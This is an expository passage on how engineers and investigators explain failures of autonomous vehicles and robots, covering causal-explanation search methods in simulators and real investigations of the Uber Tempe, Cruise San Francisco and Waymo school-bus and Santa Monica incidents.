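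The exhaustive search is an easy opponent, because it continues through all the sets even after it has found the answer. A search that tested small sets first could stop much sooner. For the crashes with 12 obstacles, a median of 1,024 runs corresponds to ten observed obstacles, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten obstacles form only

1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176

sets with three members or fewer. A search in order of size would therefore find a three-obstacle explanation in at most 176 runs, about half as many as the guided search needed.

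### What would have avoided the crash

A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a rare failure. They can keep the three obstacles that matter, vary everything else and produce many similar crashes for testing. But the explanation does not show how to avoid the crash, because a different set of obstacles may also be enough to cause it.

For that purpose, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, define a necessary explanation. It is a set N such that

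R(A without N) ≠ R(A)

and no smaller set inside N also changes the outcome. The search for a sufficient explanation starts from an empty track and adds obstacles, while the search for a necessary one starts from the original scene and takes them away.

In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, even though those two alone would not cause it. Removing obstacle 6 also prevents it, but that result is obvious because the car cannot hit an obstacle that isn't there.

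The theory uses necessary explanations to define an obstacle's degree of responsibility, which the sample runs in the guided search estimate. If the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle has k members, its degree of responsibility is

1/k

and an obstacle that is in no necessary explanation scores 0. In the example, obstacle 6 scores 1, while obstacles 1 and 3 score ½ each. These scores already add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame. A low score means that many other things would have had to change as well.

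A crash can have several explanations of each kind, and neither kind can be deduced from the other. An investigator who knows only that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to cause the crash would need more runs to learn that obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient, and therefore that removing obstacle 3 wouldn't prevent the crash.

Even a complete list of sufficient explanations would not identify the smallest set of obstacles whose removal avoids the crash. Removing one obstacle from every set on the list would certainly avoid it, since every scene that reproduces the crash contains one of these sets. But removing fewer obstacles might also work. An obstacle can prevent a crash by making the car swerve early, so removing or keeping one can change the car's path in ways the list does not predict. Conversely, knowing that removing obstacles 1 and 3 avoids the crash does not indicate that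 obstacle 5 helped to cause it.

Under this definition, "avoid" means only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so it might still hit something else. An engineer who wants a safe scene has to check separately for other failures.

Yaacov and colleagues adapted the guided search to necessary explanations and tested it on 15 track designs in two simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more detailed MetaDrive. Each design had 100 crashes, with 15 to 19 obstacles. To rule out the trivial answer, they did not let the program remove the obstacle the car had hit. This time, the exhaustive search tested small sets first and stopped at the first success, which made the comparison fairer. The guided search still needed fewer runs in every setting, with reductions ranging from 78 percent on one LiteRacer track (447 runs down to 97) to 5 percent on a MetaDrive curve (340 down to 324).

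### The comparison with DeCaF and random search

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and an engineer may want to know whether moving it slightly would have prevented the failure. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes DeCaF, a tool that searches for such small changes. It trains a model on simulated runs, both passed and failed, to learn which inputs tend to cause failure. It then uses the model to propose changes to the failed run, checks each one in the simulator, and turns the successful changes into a rule. For a cruise control that must stay 50 metres behind the car ahead, the rule might be that the leading car decelerates at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared during the first five seconds.

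Such a rule gives amounts and times, which a list of obstacles can't. But the changes it is based on may include unnecessary ones. In the main example, the engine of a car with an automatic gearbox exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within ten seconds. DeCaF lowers the throttle at the start, applies more brake from about 17 to 33 seconds, and lowers the throttle again after 35 seconds. If the requirement concerns only the first ten seconds, the braking and the second throttle change come too late to affect whether the car meets it.

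Yaacov and colleagues make a similar criticism of such methods in general. They tested DeCaF against their own approach and a random search. Each method had up to 400 runs per crash to find a scene close to the original that avoided the original failure. Their approach used a third of the runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations.

In LiteRacer, their approach and random search always succeeded, while DeCaF missed some cases. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but theirs succeeded most often. Their approach also produced scenes closer to the original than DeCaF's in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. On one track with 15 obstacles, its average distance from the original was 0.25, compared with 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search. DeCaF also took longer, with 18 minutes on that track compared with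 11 for each of the other two.

The random search succeeded every time, which shows that avoiding a crash in LiteRacer is easy. The advantage of necessary explanations there is that they change less of the scene. The comparison may also put DeCaF at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Ghazal and colleagues designed it for signals such as throttle and brake, not for the positions of obstacles.

### From a test track to a road accident

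Real accidents rarely meet these methods' assumptions. The obstacles on the test tracks never move or react. In a rerun of a street accident, removing a parked van also changes what the cyclist behind it does, so an investigator has to decide how the cyclist would have ridden without it.

The methods also rely on the same scene always producing the same outcome. Some driving models use random numbers to generate their paths, so an investigator has to compare how often they crash with and without an object. To distinguish a crash rate of 80 percent from one of 60 percent by the usual statistical standards, the investigator needs about 80 runs of each scene. A search that takes 399 runs when outcomes don't vary would then take about 32,000.

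The results also depend on the simulator's accuracy. If its fog is easier to see through than real fog, the network may detect a pedestrian in simulation whom it missed on the road. Even if the unchanged scene reproduces the accident, the simulator may be wrong about the changed scenes.

The investigator also needs a working copy of the software, along with the recorded state and timing described earlier, but nobody has to inspect the code. This suits an outside investigator, because a manufacturer may agree to run a controller on scenes supplied by an outsider while refusing to hand over the code.

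Finally, the answers are about the scene, not the faulty part of the machine. Suppose a car's network fails to detect a pedestrian whom a person would easily have seen. The car would hit the pedestrian even on an otherwise empty street, so the pedestrian alone is a sufficient explanation, and also a necessary one. Both answers are correct, but they don't help anyone repair the car.

### Replacing a component with a correct one

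To find the faulty part, engineers can leave the scene unchanged and replace part of the software's output. They can supply perfect perception in a simulator, but not on a real road, because the simulator contains the true position of every object.

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, built a tool on this idea for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The tool can substitute correct outputs for four components: perception, prediction (where other road users will go), localisation (where the car is) and control (which makes the car follow its planned path). It has no correct substitute for the planner that chooses the path, because nobody has a planner that always finds the best path in time. The tool therefore works by elimination:

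1. Correct all the other components together. If the failure still occurs, blame the planner.
2. Otherwise, correct one component at a time, beginning with perception, and blame the first one whose correction prevents the failure.
3. For that component, find the last moment at which a switch to correct outputs would still have prevented the failure.

The third step repeatedly halves the period in question. A component that produces ten outputs a second produces 1,200 in two minutes, and about 11 reruns can narrow these down to a single output. If the system failed to detect a pedestrian, the result would be the last frame in which the car could still have stopped in time, about 12 metres from the pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour. When the tool identifies the planner as the cause, it searches instead for the first planned path that breaks a rule.

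Wan and colleagues tested the tool on eight real bugs and on faults they inserted themselves. It identified the right component every time, and the right individual output in all but one test. The tool took between 2 and 17 minutes to diagnose each real bug. An experienced researcher on the team often needed half a day or more to understand a single drive.

This perfect score is limited evidence of the tool's accuracy. Seven of the eight real bugs were in the planner, which the tool identifies as the cause by ruling out the other components. Only one real bug tested whether the tool can tell those other components apart. Each inserted fault affected a single component, so these faults did not test the tool's assumption that only one component is at fault.

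Wan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that some driverless cars travel as far as 18,000 miles without a person having to take over, so two independent faults in the same mile would be extremely rare. But faults in different components may not be independent, because low sun or an unusual road user can disrupt perception and prediction at the same moment.

Correcting one component at a time is a "but for" test and has the same weaknesses. If two components each have an error that could cause the crash by itself, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, and the tool finds no cause. If correcting either one would prevent the crash, the tool identifies whichever it tests first. This could matter for the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, which Wan and colleagues use as their motivating example. The car's perception system kept reclassifying the pedestrian, which erased her tracking history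 and led to a wrong prediction of her path. Correct perception or correct prediction alone might have prevented the crash, but the tool would identify perception as the cause.

Investigators may also blame the planner for an unavoidable crash. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the car will hit the pedestrian even if every component except the planner is corrected.

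Two runs of Apollo are never quite identical, so their outputs don't line up. The tool matches outputs by the car's position, speed and acceleration, so it may treat one at 3.0 metres along the road and one at 3.1 metres as the same moment. Wan and colleagues suspect that the one wrong answer came from a moment with no close match in the rerun.

Once the tool has found a faulty output, engineers can look for the code that caused it. In one case, the car stopped for two obstacles that were entirely outside its lane. Wan and colleagues compared the lines of code that ran during this decision with those that ran during a successful one. The comparison narrowed some 400,000 lines to 53, which included the check for whether the car had room to pass. The cause was a safety margin that did not adapt to the situation.

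*ROCAS* (2024) describes a method that changes the scene and the software's settings together to identify both the object that triggered the accident and the setting that was wrong. For the car that stopped for no good reason, it would identify the two obstacles and the safety margin, which is closer to what people usually mean by the cause.

### Learning causes from many runs

Engineers can learn in advance what tends to make a system fail, instead of starting a new search after each failure. Elimelech and colleagues cite Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, who learn a causal model from simulation data and use it to explain robot failures. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities.

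Suppose that such a model is based on 10,000 simulated trials in which a warehouse robot lifts boxes. The robot drops 40 percent of the boxes that weigh more than 10 kilograms when its grip is over 2 centimetres off centre, and 2 percent of all other boxes. If a real robot drops a 12-kilogram box that it held 3 centimetres off centre, an investigator can use the model to identify the off-centre grip as a likely reason and suggest a centred grip as the remedy.

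A model built from earlier trials gives an answer immediately, without any reruns, but the answer describes what usually happens. If the box slipped because it was wet, and the trials included no wet boxes, the model won't include that cause. Elimelech and colleagues therefore prefer actual causality, because they want to explain one particular failure, which may be rare.

### Sampling other ways the traffic could have moved

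Traffic creates a different problem, because other drivers respond to what the car does. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with CEMA, a method that explains why a car took an action, whether or not anything went wrong. CEMA goes back to a moment before the action, simulates many possible futures from there using a probabilistic model of the traffic, and records whether the car takes the same action in each.

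In one example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA divides each simulated future into short periods and describes what the other vehicles did in each. It then trains a simple classifier to predict from these descriptions whether the car changes lanes. The features with the most weight in the classifier become the explanation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle ahead slows down in 50 of 100 futures. The car changes lanes in 45 of these and in only 5 of the others, so the slowing vehicle ranks high as a cause. A second calculation gives the purpose of the action. For each thing that the car values, such as a short journey, CEMA computes

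w = (average value in futures with the action) − (average value in futures without it)

If the journey takes 30 seconds on average with the lane change and 36 without it, CEMA ranks saving time high as a purpose of the lane change. It can then answer "why did you change lanes?" with "to decrease the time to reach the goal", and answer a follow-up question by giving the other vehicle's speed.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on simulated driving scenarios for which experts had written explanations. They report that it identified the same causes as the experts, even with many vehicles present, and that it still worked with a less accurate traffic model. Participants in a user study rated its explanations at least as highly as ones written by people.

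The ranking relies on correlation, which can mislead. If the vehicle ahead always switches on its brake lights when it slows down, the two features predict the lane change equally well, and the ranking cannot show which one the car responded to. An investigator could find out by rerunning the scene with the brake lights of the vehicle ahead on but its speed unchanged. CEMA is therefore good for finding likely causes in busy traffic, while a deliberate rerun is better for confirming one of them.

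### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Someone has to suggest a possible cause, such as the van, the fog or the safety margin, before anyone can test it. Language models are good at suggesting causes, and a simulator can check them.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of work to build tests for known failures. To check whether a repair has removed a bug, engineers need scenes that differ from the original but would trigger the same bug. A language model reads the record of a simulated failure, proposes a cause and suggests variations in the weather, the route or the other road users. Ordinary code turns the suggestions into scenes that the simulator can run. The driving system Autoware then drives through them, and people review the results.

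For each of 30 failures, the researchers asked six language models for two new scenes apiece. They compared each model's first scene for each failure, 180 in all, with another 180 that the same models produced from only a summary of the original scene and a label such as "collision".

| Result, out of 180 scenes | With a proposed cause | With only a summary and label |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule violation occurred | 94 | 87 |
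| Reviewers confirmed the same cause | 65 | 53 |
| Reviewers confirmed the same cause or found partial evidence of it | 99 | 80 |

The difference in confirmed cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104). It is clearer when partial evidence also counts (p = 0.011). Both p values are probably too low, because the calculation treats the 180 pairs of scenes as independent although they come from only 30 failures. The reviewers also judged both sets of scenes against a description of the cause that a language model had helped write, and only one set had been generated from that description. The benefit of proposing a cause first is therefore plausible but not well established.

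The table gives stronger evidence that the car may break a rule in a new scene for a different reason than in the original. In one case, the car originally collided with another road user in its path, but in the scene generated from the label alone, it ran a red light.

The method also worked much better on simple failures. When it used a proposed cause, reviewers confirmed the same cause in 62.5 percent of the new scenes for failures that had broken one rule, but in only 5.6 percent for those that had broken three. For nine failures, none of the first scenes reproduced the cause. Cao and colleagues gave one of the language models the results and let it try again for up to four more rounds, which solved three of the nine. The last two rounds solved none, although the model had the most earlier attempts to learn from by then.

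Language models can also suggest causes to people who choose training data. In *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a system based on GPT-4o suggested why a driving model's planned path led to a collision, for example because rain had made the road slippery and reduced visibility, and then requested artificial training videos of similar situations. The driving model's collision rate was 0.19 percent after training on these videos and 0.31 percent after training on artificial videos that were not chosen this way. The diagnoses were evidently useful for selecting videos, but they may still have been wrong about individual failures. Rerunning the rain case on a dry road would test whether the rain mattered.

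When investigators can't recreate the scene of a failure, they have to work from the recording. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that does this for heavy-vehicle software, ranking possible causes without rerunning anything. The top-ranked cause may be the component that shows the symptom, while the bug is somewhere else. The paper cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robotic systems, which found that failures often involved several components even when the repair changed only one file.

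## How crash investigations turn records into findings

Investigators of a real crash work from a single event and the records that survived it, and the manufacturer often holds most of those records. They can't rerun the crash hundreds of times, as an engineer with a simulator can. In the United States, one crash can lead an independent safety agency to look for ways to prevent a repetition, the manufacturer to commission its own inquiry, and a regulator to examine whether the vehicles have a defect.

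### How an independent investigation proceeds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US agency that investigates transport accidents. It cannot fine a company or order a recall. It publishes an account of what happened, a formal statement of the probable cause, and safety recommendations. An investigation usually goes through these stages:

1. Investigators secure the vehicle, its stored data and any video before someone overwrites or alters them.
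2. The NTSB names the parties to the investigation, which are organisations that can supply records or technical knowledge.
3. Specialist groups collect facts. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, one group produced a 16-page study of the driving software, NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.
4. The investigators combine the records into one timeline, which often means reconciling the clocks of several devices.
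5. They test possible explanations, for example by measuring from how far away a driver could have seen a pedestrian.
6. NTSB staff write the analysis, and the board's members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations.

The manufacturer is normally a party to an NTSB investigation. It helps establish the facts, but the NTSB writes the analysis. This arrangement is a compromise, because a company's engineers understand its logs best but also have an interest in the result. Other parties can bring evidence that the company doesn't control. In an investigation of a driverless car that passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, the parties are the car's operator, Waymo, and the school district, whose bus carried several cameras.

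The process is slow, and the NTSB took 20 months to adopt its report on the Tempe crash, from March 2018 to November 2019. Before a final report, the NTSB may publish a preliminary one, which gives facts but does not state a cause, and which may change.

Recommendations also take effect only if others act on them. In December 2019, NTSB (2019) sent NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the recommendations from its Tempe investigation and asked for a response within 90 days. One was to require companies that test developmental driving systems on public roads to submit safety self-assessments. NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days, but replying did not oblige it to adopt the recommendations.

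### Company inquiries and defect cases

A manufacturer can start its own inquiry immediately, with full access to its logs, code and staff. It also chooses the investigators, sets their questions and has considerable influence over how much the public can read. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the findings, even if they are true.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation investigates whether a group of vehicles has a safety defect. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and sends the manufacturer questions, as in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). If the manufacturer decides on a recall, it files a report that describes the defect and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the report, but the explanation is the manufacturer's. If incidents continue after the recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

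A defect case can succeed without a complete explanation of any single incident, because repeated unsafe behaviour may be enough to justify a recall. NTSB investigators may also examine factors outside the vehicle, such as how a company supervised its operators.

### Tempe: a failure that the trace explained

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

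The software recorded the output of its separate perception, prediction and planning stages. Bus and Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until then, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, describes the last moments in more detail.

| Time before impact | What the software concluded | What the car did |
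|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | It detected an object | Continued |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | The object's class changed several times | Continued |
| 1.5 seconds | An unmoving object was partly in the lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 seconds | A moving bicycle was on a collision course | Abandoned the plan, without braking hard |
| 0.2 seconds | A slowdown was under way | Alerted the operator |

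The changes in classification mattered because the software discarded the object's tracking history each time. From two positions a second apart, a tracker can estimate that a pedestrian is crossing at 1.4 metres per second and predict that they will be another 5.6 metres across the road four seconds later. With only the latest position and no way to estimate speed from it, Uber's software treated Herzberg as stationary, although its sensors had been detecting her for seconds.

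The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres per second, so it was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 23 metres. At 19 metres per second, a car covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, so the software recognised the danger at about the last moment when immediate full braking could have prevented the collision.

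But the car did not brake fully. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system to switch off whenever the computer was driving. The design relied on the operator, who was looking down towards her phone.

The NTSB could explain this without examining the neural network's weights. The recorded classes and predictions showed that the perception system detected something in time, but the software then failed to predict its path. The failure came from ordinary, readable code that discarded an object's past positions when its class changed, and from a design that, according to the NTSB, did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The reason the network switched between classes remained unknown. Engineers would want to know it, but they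 could repair the tracker without it by keeping the past positions.

An end-to-end system might have left investigators only sensor data and commands, which would have shown little more than that the car failed to brake for a visible person.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's weak assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. These findings are consistent with the software timeline, because the NTSB asked what had allowed an unfinished system to kill someone, and Uber had chosen an attentive operator as the protection against that. The probable cause does not mention the tracking fault, so it does not explain the car's decision.

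Uber also tested new software and told the NTSB that it would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). At 19 metres per second, the car would have been more than 76 metres away from her, over three times the distance it needed to stop. The claim is plausible, but it came from Uber, whose engineers already knew which scene the software had to handle. A stronger test would vary the pedestrian's speed, the lighting and what she was pushing.

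### San Francisco: false beliefs after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), an engineer who studies driverless car safety, used both reports to analyse the crash. The published document contains 109 pages by the lawyers and 86 by Exponent, with parts of the technical analysis blacked out.

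Another car, in the next lane and about one car length ahead of the taxi, had hit the woman first and thrown her into the taxi's path. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi's sensors detected the first collision, and it slowed slightly just before it hit her.

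The car drove on because its software made three errors. It failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It treated the event as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. If the software had correctly recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have stayed where it was.

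A faithful explanation of the manoeuvre would be "I pulled over because I believed that something had hit my side". As with the missed pedestrian in the earlier examples, this gives the real reason, but the belief was false. The rule was sensible for a minor scrape that left the car blocking a lane, but dangerous when the software could be wrong about the kind of collision. A needless stop delays traffic, while a needless pull-over can crush someone. A safer rule would require positive evidence that nobody is under the car before it moves. The fault was therefore partly in perception and partly in a decision rule that relied on it too heavily.

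It is unclear whether correcting one of the three errors would have kept the car still, or whether that would have required correcting several. To find out, an outsider would need to rerun the software with the errors corrected one at a time and in combination.

Control of the data mattered even more after the crash than during the technical analysis. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said, among other things, that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, which Cruise acknowledged when it released the findings. Because Cruise had the recordings, an official who saw only the first impact could have concluded that the taxi stopped after hitting someone whom another car had thrown in front of it.

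The lawyers' review had limited independence. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The review quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. This is a good reason to doubt its completeness on GM's role, but a much weaker reason to doubt the technical sequence, which came from a separate firm and was unfavorable to Cruise.

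A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission helped make the findings public by ordering Cruise to attach the lawyers' report to a settlement motion. Cruise then notified the commission that it had released the report. Luu, who published notes on the report, thought that four out of five news stories about it were probably written by people who hadn't read it.

Cruise's chief executive resigned as a result, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also recalled its cars to change how they responded after a collision. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, so Cruise had little chance to show that the repaired software worked on the road without a driver.

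### Austin: the explanation behind a recall

Waymo's school-bus recall has been tested for much longer. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a case after a media report that a Waymo car had driven past a stopped bus near children getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

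Austin's school district was also collecting evidence and had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). In that email, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had a software fix. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

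Described in terms of beliefs and goals, the car falsely believed it was obstructing a priority vehicle and had the goal of not doing so. The error began in prediction and became dangerous when the decision layer ranked clearing the way above waiting for the bus. Waymo corrected this ranking so that a car that should stay stopped for a school bus would no longer move out of the way. It installed the new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

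The explanation fits the dates of many incidents. Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September, soon after it deployed the release widely, and attributed 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six passings in Atlanta "since May". If any of these happened before the August release, the release cannot have caused it, and the cars could fail in at least one other way.

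The remedy also made the explanation harder to test, because the same release contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses. If the passings had stopped, nobody could have told from the road record alone which change was responsible. Waymo could separate the effects by replaying recorded encounters with one change at a time.

### Austin: the wrong answer from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its empty cars passed another school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based partly on video.

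The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it. Nobody was hurt.

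On the bus's cameras, this would look like the earlier failures, in which a car stopped and then moved off too soon, so an investigator who had only that video might have blamed the same fault. The exchange with the agent suggests a different cause. Waymo had programmed its cars to keep waiting for a school bus with active signals, but that rule applies only if the car has identified one. If the agent's "No" overrode that identification, the repaired rule could have worked as intended and still let the car go.

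The agent's answer was wrong, but the preliminary report does not establish why. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have been an answer to either part. The agent may have seen a poor or delayed image, or one captured between two flashes. To find out why the agent was wrong, investigators need the exact image on the agent's screen, the time it took to arrive and the instructions that agents receive.

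Investigators also need a record of what the car's perception system detected and how confident it was. The car had already stopped, but its question to the agent implies that it was uncertain. If the system had detected the extended stop arms with high confidence, a designer could have made the car ask the agent to confirm the answer, or keep waiting. If it had not detected them, the car was relying on an agent more than a thousand miles away to solve a difficult perception problem, with no other check remaining.

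The NTSB is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added a 25 March incident in which a Waymo vehicle passed illegally, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The school district had asked Waymo not to operate while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use for suspending operations once it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. Explaining the fault doesn't answer this, because a company can understand a defect well and still expose people to it while engineers prepare the repair.

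### Did the repair work?

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and NHTSA will assess whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the school bus safety violations happened after Waymo had reported the fix complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

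Investigators can test an explanation by checking whether a repair based on it works. If the mistaken belief about priority vehicles had been the only cause, and the new software had corrected it in every case, the passings should have stopped. They continued, so the repair was incomplete, there was another cause, or both. The incident of 12 January is fairly strong evidence of another cause, but that cause can't account for all the other passings.

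The repair may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo replaced it, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. In an invented example, 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school would put 60 percent of them after the repair, although the weekly rate fell from about 2.2 to 1. The later count may also be higher because the fleet drove more miles, or because schools reported incidents more carefully once they knew about the problem.

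NHTSA has not published the figures needed for this calculation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. To judge the remedy, the regulator needs the date, software version and cause of each incident in which a car passed a stopped school bus, and the number of times a car waited correctly for one.

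Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is weak evidence that its vehicles stopped illegally passing school buses. A citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the first event in Waymo's own recall report did not lead to one. There were also fewer school buses to pass during the summer holidays.

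Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. According to the NTSB, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary cars. Comparing the violation rates of human drivers and driverless cars would help show whether driverless cars make the streets safer overall, but it wouldn't explain why Waymo's software drove a car past a stopped bus or show whether the repair was adequate.

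### Santa Monica: a child between parked cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened a case five days later in response to a crash report from Waymo, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses footage from the Waymo car's cameras and a school surveillance camera to describe the crash. A girl got out of the last vehicle in a queue and ran into the road between it and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling in the opposite direction at 17 miles an hour (27 kilometres an hour). It braked, hit her with the right side of its front and stopped almost immediately.

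The car was travelling at 17 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needed about 3.6 metres to stop. If the girl had come into view half a second before the car reached her, it would have had 3.8 metres, barely enough even if it braked instantly. A tenth of a second makes a large difference here, so investigators must match the school camera's clock to the car's log to find out how quickly the software reacted.

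Investigators may also have to ask whether the car should have been going more slowly. "A child ran out from behind a large vehicle" may be a faithful explanation of the late braking, but it doesn't justify the speed. Children often appear between stopped cars outside a school in the morning, and a decision rule could account for that before the perception system detects anyone. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause for this collision or for the Austin incidents.

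### Who held the records and who interpreted them

In all of these cases, the company held the records of what its software had believed and chosen.

| Case | Holder of the internal records | Who interpreted them | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Uber | The NTSB, with Uber's help | Tracking and prediction, with an inattentive operator as the probable cause |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise | Exponent, hired by Cruise | Perception of the collision and the car's position, and a rule that relied on them |
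| School buses, autumn 2025 | Waymo | Waymo, in its recall report | Prediction, and the order of precedence in the decision layer |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Waymo | The NTSB, still investigating | Not established, but a remote agent gave a wrong answer |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Waymo | The NTSB and NHTSA, still investigating | Not established |

In the Waymo cases, cameras on buses and schools made investigators less dependent on the company. Their footage can prove that a car passed a bus, even if the company never reports it. But only the company's internal records can show whether the car failed to recognise the bus, treated it as an obstruction, or followed incorrect advice.

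The Tempe investigation produced the most convincing explanation of a software failure because investigators outside the company had a detailed trace and the authority to publish what they found. The Cruise inquiry had a similarly detailed record, but redactions limit what readers can verify. Waymo's recall explanation is clear and specific, but the public has almost none of the data behind it. It deserves moderate confidence as an explanation of the autumn incidents, but very little as a complete explanation of why the cars pass school buses.

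Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors who investigate incidents to understand and reduce risks, not to assign blame or liability. They can enter premises, take evidence and require people to provide information. Their purpose resembles the NTSB's, but they investigate only automated vehicles. These powers should make it harder for a company to withhold a recording, but inspectors can't recover what the system inferred about its surroundings if the car never stored it.

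### Practising on staged accidents

Robots in homes have no equivalent of the NTSB. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues proposed a framework for investigating accidents with social robots, which look after or entertain people. It combines the ethical black box described earlier with interviews and a formal process modelled on air and rail investigations. The RoboTIPS team planned to test it on staged accidents, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators.

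In one of Winfield's imagined cases, a care robot should call for help if an older woman stops moving. A neighbour finds her on the floor and the robot wandering about, having raised no alarm. The robot may have failed to detect her, detected her but classified her as asleep, or tried to call over a broken internet connection. Investigators could use the robot's recorder to find out which happened if its designers had used the optional fields for decisions and reasons. Interviews could reveal that someone had switched off the alarm after too many false calls, or had moved the furniture.

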